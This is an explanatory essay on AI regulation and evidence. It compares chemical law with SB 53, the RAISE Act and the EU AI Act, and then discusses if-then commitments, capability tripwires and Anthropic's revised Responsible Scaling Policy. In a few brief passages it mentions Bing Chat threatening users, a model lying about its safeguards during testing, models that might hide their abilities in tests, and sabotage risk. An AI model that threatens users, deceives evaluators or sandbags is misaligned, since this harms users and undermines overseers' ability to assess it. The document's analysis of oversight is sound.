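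In 2006, the European Union put the burden of proof on companies with a regulation called REACH. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year has to register it, with data on its hazards and uses, before selling it.

| | US law of 1976 | REACH registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | The EPA | The company |
| What must they show? | The chemical may be dangerous, or exposure is large | What the hazards are and how to use the chemical safely |
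| To what standard? | Substantial evidence | A set list of data, longer for larger quantities |
| By when? | Before ordering tests | Before selling the chemical |
| What if they do not show it? | The company need not test, and may go on selling | The company may not sell |

The European rule is a shift, because it changes the default, but only for missing data. Once a company has registered a chemical, the authorities generally have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. If the data are complete but inconclusive, the chemical usually stays on sale. (For a short list of especially worrying substances, the company has to apply for permission and justify each use.)

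REACH also shows that requiring companies to produce evidence does not ensure that the evidence is good. European regulators have found many registration files incomplete, and a company can meet a deadline with poor data if nobody checks. Congress revised the American law in 2016, and the EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk.

### How the evidence gets skewed

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that AI legislators face a similar problem. They don't oppose using evidence, but they argue that because the existing evidence is biased as well as scarce, a legislature that waits for more will overlook some risks more than others.

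One cause is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid putting problems in writing. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. Ford lost a well-known case partly because its staff had written about the dangers of one of its cars.

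Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. Subtle differences in how the chatbot describes members of that group are much harder to detect, and they persist in models that have stopped making insults. Standard tests can mislead too. Researchers examined a set of tests meant to measure whether models were harmless and found that many mostly measured how capable the models were.

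Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose earlier successful flights helped engineers dismiss warnings.

The last cause is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of their AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. In other industries, researchers with industry funding have been more likely to reach conclusions that suit the industry, though the 88 percent figure doesn't show that the same is true of AI faculty.

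The argument about money is less convincing for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms such as bias, because AI companies themselves publish much of the most alarming research on their models. Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that executives who stress the danger make themselves look like the only people who can manage it, and so gain influence over the rules. If that is right, the companies' research could exaggerate these risks. Outsiders who see only what companies choose to publish can't tell which way the evidence is skewed. That is a good reason to require companies to disclose the underlying data, but not to assume that the risks are worse than they look.

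### Ignorance as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues think that a lack of evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules. For example, a government that doesn't know whether a food ingredient is harmful may reasonably wait to ban it, which would be a substantive rule, but not knowing what people are eating is the reason to require nutrition labels, which is a process rule.

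The senator who considered delaying a rule gained from the delay only because researchers were going to find out within a year whether the models were dangerous. If developers hold the facts and don't have to share them, researchers may learn little in that year. A process rule that requires disclosure can make the delay worthwhile.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks and tests models. Nine are documents that developers would have to produce:

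- a registration for each advanced model
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessment
- an independent risk assessment
- a plan for reducing the risks
- regular reports on use and effects after release
- an outline of security measures
- an account of the computing power used
- any procedures for shutting the model down

One more would give the public redacted copies of the documents and the authorities full ones, and another would let courts compare a company's documents with those of its rivals. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

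They then checked how many of these objectives seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. Counting the entries in their comparison gives these totals:

| | Met in full | Met in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
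| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The totals don't measure enforcement, and they give a minor form the same weight as an institute with staff who can test models. The United States, Canada and Britain had each met only one objective, by having such an institute. Nobody had met the objective of letting courts compare developers' documents, although the final version of SB 1047 would have done so in California.

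### What process rules cost

Casper and colleagues wrote that process rules "usually pose significantly lower burdens" than substantive ones. They called the risk from registration "practically negligible", since a company wrongly caught by a threshold based on computing power would only have to do some unnecessary paperwork. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take the most demanding measures on the list, such as risk assessments.

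The 15 objectives vary widely in cost. The claim that the cost is small holds for registration, since filling in a form takes an afternoon. But a serious assessment of biological risk might need a trial like the one with 153 novices, which cost $1.9 million. That is 0.4 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 38 percent for one that earns $5 million. The cost is therefore small only if the rule exempts small companies or requires less of them.

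The argument from existing promises has another weakness. If a company already does everything a rule requires, complying costs it little but also produces little new evidence. Most of the new evidence would come from companies that don't yet do these things, and they would have to start paying for them. For companies that already do them, the rule's main benefit is that it would prevent them from quietly stopping.

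Gathering evidence costs governments money too. Bommasani and colleagues call incident reporting comparatively cheap, since a company pays only when something goes wrong. But they cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run its mandatory incident reporting system. They expect the benefits to be much larger, because cyberattacks do so much damage. They admit that reporting can fail even when the law requires it, as has happened with reactions to vaccines.

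A process rule can also have the effect of a ban. Under the June version of SB 1047, a company that could not find an auditor in time would have had to keep its model off the market. A rule requiring companies to publish test results before release is milder, because the company controls when it finishes. Legislators who want the evidence without the ban should specify what happens if the evidence is late, and a fine is usually enough.

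Companies also worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that new rules would follow only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from its own access to information. Hiscott adds that legislators would have to pass a separate substantive law before companies faced real restrictions.

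This is a good answer to the claim that process rules lead automatically to bans, but a weaker answer to the worry about lawsuits, because Casper and colleagues want courts to use the documents and so intend the extra liability. The information may also be one-sided. An incident database records what goes wrong, but not the times a model helps a doctor make the right diagnosis. Legislators who read only incident reports would overestimate how harmful AI is, just as they would underestimate it if they read only company announcements. They also need figures on how much people use the models, so that they can calculate the rate of incidents.

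### A charge of undisclosed interests

Casper and colleagues made a more personal complaint about the seventeen academics who called for a "high evidentiary standard" in September 2024. Five of them had ties to companies that AI laws might affect, but their article listed only their universities. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded AI or data companies. Casper and colleagues called these ties "conveniently hidden".

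In October 2024 the academics added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues were not satisfied, because the note did not name the companies. Many of the academics published a new version of their argument in *Science* in July 2025, and that paper listed company roles for Li, Liang and Stoica, among others.

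The complaint about disclosure was fair. A legislator who reads that strong laws need strong evidence would want to know that one author runs research at Meta. But "hidden" goes too far, since these positions were public. The ties also don't explain the article's recommendations. It favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, which would have applied to Meta, and twelve of its seventeen authors were not accused of having such ties. Casper and colleagues thanked two of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussing their paper with them.

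### Tobacco, oil and false alarms

Casper and colleagues ask readers to match three quotations to their speakers, to show how old the demand for more evidence is. The speakers are a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist who argued against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and her colleagues in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But someone defending a harmless product against a baseless scare would sound the same, so readers can't tell from the resemblance who is right.

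By 1954 the American Cancer Society had found that smokers' death rate was 52 percent higher than non-smokers'. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research but publicly stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. In 1966 the government required its first warning, a single line saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Weaker federal rules then overrode stricter state ones. The companies' documents became public mainly through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies at least $200 billion over the next 25 years.

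AI companies resemble tobacco companies in knowing more about their products than regulators do, but the evidence of harm is much weaker for AI. In the 1950s, doctors could count deaths among smokers, and tobacco companies were denying a harm that outsiders had already shown. No such count was possible for an AI catastrophe in 2024. Casper and colleagues did not show that AI companies had concealed anything like the tobacco research, and their main example of a company staying silent concerns a rude chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly said they were not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco companies.

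Oil companies are a closer parallel, because the dispute was about a forecast. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected future warming, and 63 to 83 percent of their projections were accurate, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". A regulator with access to that research could have acted on good forecasts well before the damage was obvious.

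But people remember tobacco and climate change because those warnings were right. For *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, and concluded that the critics were right about only four. These were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, measures against the sweetener saccharin, measures against irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never regulated.

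Hansen and Tickner found four real false alarms among 88 cases that somebody had already called false alarms. That figure measures how often those critics were right, not how often precaution is mistaken. They also didn't count a case as a false alarm while scientists still disagreed about it, which lowers the count. And if a government restricts a harmless product, companies may give up on it and researchers may lose interest, so nobody discovers the mistake.

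The four false alarms were not all harmless, either. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness. Anyone who cites tobacco to show that waiting is deadly should also address the harm done by acting early on swine flu.

These histories support making companies share what they know, whether or not their products prove harmful, but they don't show how dangerous AI is. Earlier access to the tobacco companies' research would have strengthened the case for regulation. For saccharin, further research showed that the way it caused tumours in rats did not apply to humans, and the United States dropped its warning label in 2000.

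### Policy that generates evidence

By the summer of 2025, some of the best-known advocates of evidence-based AI policy had moved closer to Casper and colleagues. In a 2024 statement on Stanford RegLab's website, they had warned that significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The paper in *Science* had a different emphasis. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

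The proposals overlap with the 15 objectives. Bommasani wanted companies to say more about how they reduce risks, and wanted outside experts to test models before release and publish the results, along with how much time and access they had. He also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. But he spoke of giving companies incentives to accept outside testing, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. This difference matters for the burden of production because a company that refused testing would only lose the incentive under Bommasani's approach, but would break the law if testing were required.

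The California group reached similar conclusions in June 2025, and its views had more political weight because Newsom had asked for them. The group was supposed to provide the trajectory analysis that he had found missing from SB 1047, but Bommasani and colleagues did not produce a single forecast. They summarised what models could do and how fast they were improving, and reported that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

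The group was clearer about what counts as evidence. It accepted harms that have already happened, but also simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. This standard conflicts with the demand for real-world examples in NetChoice's letter. But the group agreed with Casado and the seventeen academics that legislators should focus on marginal risk.

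The group's motto was "trust but verify". Developers would have to publish information about their safety practices, outsiders would check it, and the law would protect employees who reported wrongdoing. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group advised starting with a short list of reportable harms, because regulators in other fields had received so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones.

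The group suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory incident reports by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This would weaken the system, because incident reports are meant to catch what the tests missed, and even a developer with excellent tests is the first to learn when they fail.

### What the new laws require

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Senator Scott Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish their safety protocols and summaries of their risk assessments, with redactions, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. According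 to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Wiener's office, the law drew on the California group's recommendations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition.

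The EU's AI Act covers more companies and gives officials more power. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers.

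| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | The largest developers | The largest developers | The developer |
| What must they show? | How they manage catastrophic risks, and that they follow their own plan | Much the same | That they have assessed and reduced systemic risks |
| To what standard? | Largely the developer's own | Largely the developer's own | One that the Commission can enforce |
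| By when? | Before release, and within 15 days of an incident | Before release, and within 72 hours of an incident | Throughout the model's life, and when the Commission asks |
| What if they do not show it? | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three laws put a burden of production on developers. The two American laws don't regulate danger itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. If a company publishes a weak plan, follows it and reports its incidents honestly, California has no case under SB 53, however risky the model. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the law created no new liability for harm. The state can use companies' disclosures to write a stricter law, and an injured person can use them in an ordinary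 lawsuit but still has to prove carelessness.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It meets at least five of the 15 objectives of Casper and colleagues, including whistleblower protection and incident reports, but it doesn't require the yearly independent audit that the final version of SB 1047 did. Incident reports also depend on how hard a company looks for problems. A developer that catches a model lying about how well its safeguards work during a test has to tell the state if the lie makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but a developer that never runs such a test has nothing to report. The law doesn't prescribe the test, though outsiders may notice that it's missing because each company has to describe its testing in public.

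Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have had some protection if an injured person sued. That protection would have given companies a reason to produce evidence voluntarily, but also made it harder for the injured person to win. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, which matters because the companies they audit usually pay them.

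The EU comes closest to shifting the burden of proof to developers. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of persuading the Commission, and the extra duties apply if it fails. The burden is on the Commission if it wants more safeguards because of its own tests, since the concern they raise has to be "serious and substantiated". The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which no American official can do under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

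Take again the company whose tests are evenly balanced on whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In California, it has to publish a summary of those tests and may then release the model. In the EU, it may also release the model without asking permission, but it has to reduce the risk first. The Commission can ask for the full results and run its own tests. If the Commission's tests are evenly balanced too, it will struggle to show a substantiated concern, and the model will probably stay on the market.

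## Writing a rule that takes effect when a condition is met

A test result protects people only if somebody has to act on it. Under SB 53, the company with evenly balanced tests has to publish a summary of them, but it decides whether the model needs better safeguards. A legislature or a company can make that decision in advance by specifying a condition and what must happen once a model meets it.

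The best-known rules of this kind in AI are if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards are missing, the developer has to delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and governments can impose them.

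### A tripwire for weapons advice

Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could guide anyone through the process would remove this protection.

A model crosses this tripwire if its advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky had in mind an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model that only saves a trained virologist some time does not cross the tripwire.

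The ideal test would give the model to many such people and count how many built a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can instead ask novices to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, as in the trial with 153 people. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model and answer novices' questions by chat. This would show which steps people need help with, and researchers could turn the conversations into an automatic test. In 2024 most testers used the cheapest method, asking the model questions about chemistry and biology.

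A model that answers easy questions badly would probably be a poor adviser, so a bad score is reassuring. But guiding a novice through months of laboratory work is far harder than answering questions, so a good score is much weaker evidence that a model can do it. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when a model seems, from its test results, to be getting close to the tripwire.

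The commitment requires two safeguards. First, the model must reliably withhold the advice, even from determined users who try to trick it. The developer can check this by hiring a team to try to get the advice, and may rely on the safeguard only if the team fails. Second, the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, must be secure enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not release the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

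In the trial with 153 people, about 5 percent of the novices with AI completed the central tasks, half of Karnofsky's 10 percent threshold. The tasks also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed this tripwire. But the AI group had only 77 people, so the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13 percent. Somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed the tripwire, even when the tripwire is unusually precise and the trial is unusually large.

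*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) suggests how to choose tripwires. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of doing more than $100 billion. Safeguards against them should also be difficult or slow to build. If a safeguard is quick and easy to build, a company can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a condition to be met. He left out large-scale fraud because banks would improve their defences after the first cases, before the losses became overwhelming. His six candidates include weapons advice for novices, help for state cyberattacks, and the ability to automate AI research.

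### Agreeing on the condition but not the odds

The seventeen academics who called for a "high evidentiary standard" in September 2024 also wanted a blueprint for AI policy that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible responses. A condition could be a capability or a demonstrated harm. In an article that autumn, Transformer pointed out the blueprint's "striking resemblance" to if-then commitments.

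Lofgren, Newsom and Casado called for evidence without specifying what would be enough, a gap the blueprint would fill. Transformer argued that people who truly wanted evidence-based rules should name the conditions that would trigger them, and that anyone who refused might simply want no regulation. That is a little unfair, because someone may doubt that any good test exists yet, though even that person can describe a test that would change her mind.

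A conditional rule appeals to people who disagree about how likely the danger is. Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million a year, and the safeguards cost another $100 million in any year when the model meets the condition. A legislator who thinks the chance of that is 1 percent expects the rule to cost $3 million a year. One who thinks it is 50 percent expects the rule to cost $52 million a year but also thinks the safeguards are badly needed, so both can vote for it.

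They also have to trust the test. If the sceptical legislator thinks it would raise a false alarm in one harmless year out of five, she expects the rule to cost about $23 million a year, nearly eight times as much. The two legislators may then repeat their old argument, this time over how to design the test.

They also have to decide who writes the commitments and who enforces them. Transformer described three views:

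- Companies should make the commitments voluntarily.
- Governments should require companies to have commitments and keep them, but let companies write them.
- Governments should write the commitments themselves.

Transformer favoured the second option, which it thought SB 1047 had followed. It argued that competition would tempt companies to break their promises under the first, and that nobody yet knew enough about the right capabilities, tests and safeguards for the third. It also warned against waiting for a model to cross a tripwire before starting to legislate, since a law might take another 24 months. Karnofsky also thought it was too early to write particular commitments into law. He valued voluntary commitments as early experiments, but thought they were unlikely to keep risks low on their own. He wrote that governments should ultimately regulate developers more strictly than developers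 would regulate themselves.

### Four kinds of trigger

A legislature could base the condition on a capability, a company's revenue, an incident or, as SB 1047 did, computing power.

| Trigger | What it proves | How early it acts | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The model is large | Before training | Get more ability out of less computing power |
| Revenue | The company can afford the duties | Before training, if the company is already large | Train the model before it has many customers |
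| Capability | The model can do something dangerous in a test | Once the model exists, ideally before release | Test late or without much effort |
| Incident | Something has already gone wrong | After the first harm or near miss | Avoid looking for incidents, or define them narrowly |

Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But the amount needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If a dangerous model takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement halves every year, in three years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25, half of SB 53's threshold. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it better tools or instructions, which takes very little computing power.

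A revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies, and it does this well, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and be exempt. Because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies above both a revenue threshold and a computing-power threshold, a company can avoid them by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover that start-up, but also every large company that trains small models for its own use.

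A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, but its result depends on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail a test and then pass it after better instructions or further training. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A model might also hide its abilities during a test.

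An incident is the strongest proof of a risk, but it comes later than any other evidence. That makes it a poor trigger for a safeguard against pandemics. Karnofsky thought, however, that noticing and reacting may be the best way to deal with harms that build up through many small events. Fraud is a good example, since the first thousand cases do limited damage and officials can learn from them how to handle the next million.

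A legislature can combine triggers, using each where it works best. Computing power can trigger a duty to test, since testing is cheap enough to impose on some harmless models. Failing the test can then trigger the expensive safeguards, and an incident can trigger a new test of a model that passed the first one. Combining triggers doesn't solve the problem of inconclusive tests.

### When the test is inconclusive

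An if-then commitment can require safeguards only if someone shows that the model is dangerous, or it can require them unless someone rules the danger out. If a test is inconclusive, only the second version requires safeguards.

| | Act if danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Who must show something? | Whoever wants the safeguards | The developer |
| What claim? | The model has crossed the tripwire | The model is still well short of it |
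| To what standard? | For example, more likely than not | For example, a strong argument |
| By when? | Before the safeguards become compulsory | Before releasing the model without them |
| What happens if they do not show it? | No new safeguards | Safeguards or delay |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments from 2023, originally relied on tests that the company specified in advance. The second version, from October 2024, required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each dangerous capability, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This changed the default, because the company had to add safeguards if it could not make the case.

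The new default mattered seven months later, in May 2025, when Anthropic's models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests and the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Although it had not shown that the risk was high, it therefore activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial.

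Anthropic (2026) called this state of the evidence a "zone of ambiguity". Better studies had not resolved the ambiguity, partly because newer models kept making them outdated. An "act if danger is shown" rule would have left these models without the new safeguards for all nine months, and possibly for much longer.

OpenAI has taken the same approach to cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in this area as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). It had no definite evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

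Either precaution may turn out to be unnecessary, and a company is more likely to take that chance if the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic reported that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs".

Taken literally, "act unless danger is ruled out" would apply to almost every model, because, as Karnofsky conceded, a tripwire capability can probably never be ruled out completely. A workable rule has to specify how strong the case for safety must be. His December paper looked instead at evidence of danger and proposed a point at which testing could stop. A "limit eval" is the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that succeeds might still be harmless in the real world, but no further test could settle the question. Karnofsky thought developers should then arguably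 assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

Easier tests would still be useful. A developer could stop testing early if its model failed a task that any model capable of passing the limit eval could do. If the model passed the easy tests, the developer would have to run harder ones or add the safeguards, and could choose whichever was cheaper.

### Vague thresholds and late tests

By 2025 twelve AI companies had published frameworks like Anthropic's, after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

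The scores need careful interpretation. The criteria describe what mature industries do, so low scores were to be expected. But the industry's immaturity does not explain all of the gap, because a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues judged only what each framework promised, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. They also work for SaferAI, which had helped write the framework that came third.

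Vague thresholds were one of the main weaknesses. They let a company decide after a test what the threshold meant. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on dangerous capabilities. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. No company scored above 10 percent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.

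The condition can be worded more precisely. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one threshold for self-improving AI at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but an outsider could check the dates.

A second weakness is that tests can come late. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less for committing to a testing schedule. Anthropic got full marks because it had tied its tests both to a fixed period and to increases in computing power. Even so, in 2024 it reported finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed testers do worse work. That is plausible, and the three-day delay did no harm. But a company's models can improve a great deal in six months, so a longer interval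 needs a larger buffer.

The promises to stop were weak too. No company scored above 50 percent for committing to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider rivals' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. If every company does this, they can all lower their standards together without breaking a promise.

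A company can also rewrite its commitment when a model comes close to the threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues noted that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. A sceptic would expect this order of events, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

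Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, narrowing the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect its weights against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky later explained that some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right about the engineering, but an outsider can hardly tell a sensible correction from a convenient one when the company that has to meet a standard also decides what it requires and whether to change it.

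### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic rewrote its policy much more thoroughly in February 2026. Earlier versions had called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, pointed out that this language implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and that version 3.0 removed it.

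Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that any developer of it make a strong argument that the model will not significantly increase the risk. This would probably require security strong enough to stop very capable attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as good as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to share what it learns about the most worrying threats with policymakers.

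Anthropic still commits, in two situations, to delay a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it has not yet matched them. If Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are or how careful they have been, neither commitment applies.

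Version 3.0 therefore shifts the default again. When safeguards are missing, Anthropic will now carry on and explain the decision in a published Risk Report, issued every three to six months, instead of waiting. The old commitment was weaker than it sounded, because an escape clause already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent ones. As Williams and Freund described the change, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from looser ones and will tighten them if others tighten theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

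Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- The tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, so the company could not use them to persuade governments or rivals to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards that the old policy would have required for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

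The policy itself adds that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

The third reason is the strongest. A company that could not meet the standard would have to stop for years. Karnofsky doubted that this would persuade anyone else to stop while the evidence was still ambiguous, and thought people would see it as "crying wolf". He now thought the old policy had been wrong to assume that a single line could be early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to convince the world.

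The first reason is less convincing. The 2024 policy put the burden on the company because tests might be inconclusive, so inconclusive tests are not an argument against doing so. The consequences of acting on doubt had changed. ASL-3 was manageable, so Anthropic adopted it without proof of danger. The next level might have meant a long pause, and Anthropic changed the default before it had to accept one.

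Anthropic's old policy required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own if that model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped this threshold and kept a higher one. Anthropic had been planning the rewrite for much longer, as Karnofsky had argued for it for about a year.

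Critics mostly objected to the broken expectation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a main goal. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader cited Karnofsky's 2024 definition, in which developers promise to delay a model "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Most people remember that definition, but the primer it comes from also suggested an escape clause for when other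 developers don't delay, which gave careful readers some warning.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a published report of high risk will not be. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rule had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have been so expensive. Removing that penalty may make the reports more candid, but less will happen when a report is alarming.

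Anthropic's own reasoning supports one of their criticisms, that it should be campaigning harder for a law that binds all AI companies. If the problem is that no company can stop alone without losing too much to its competitors, such a law is the remedy.

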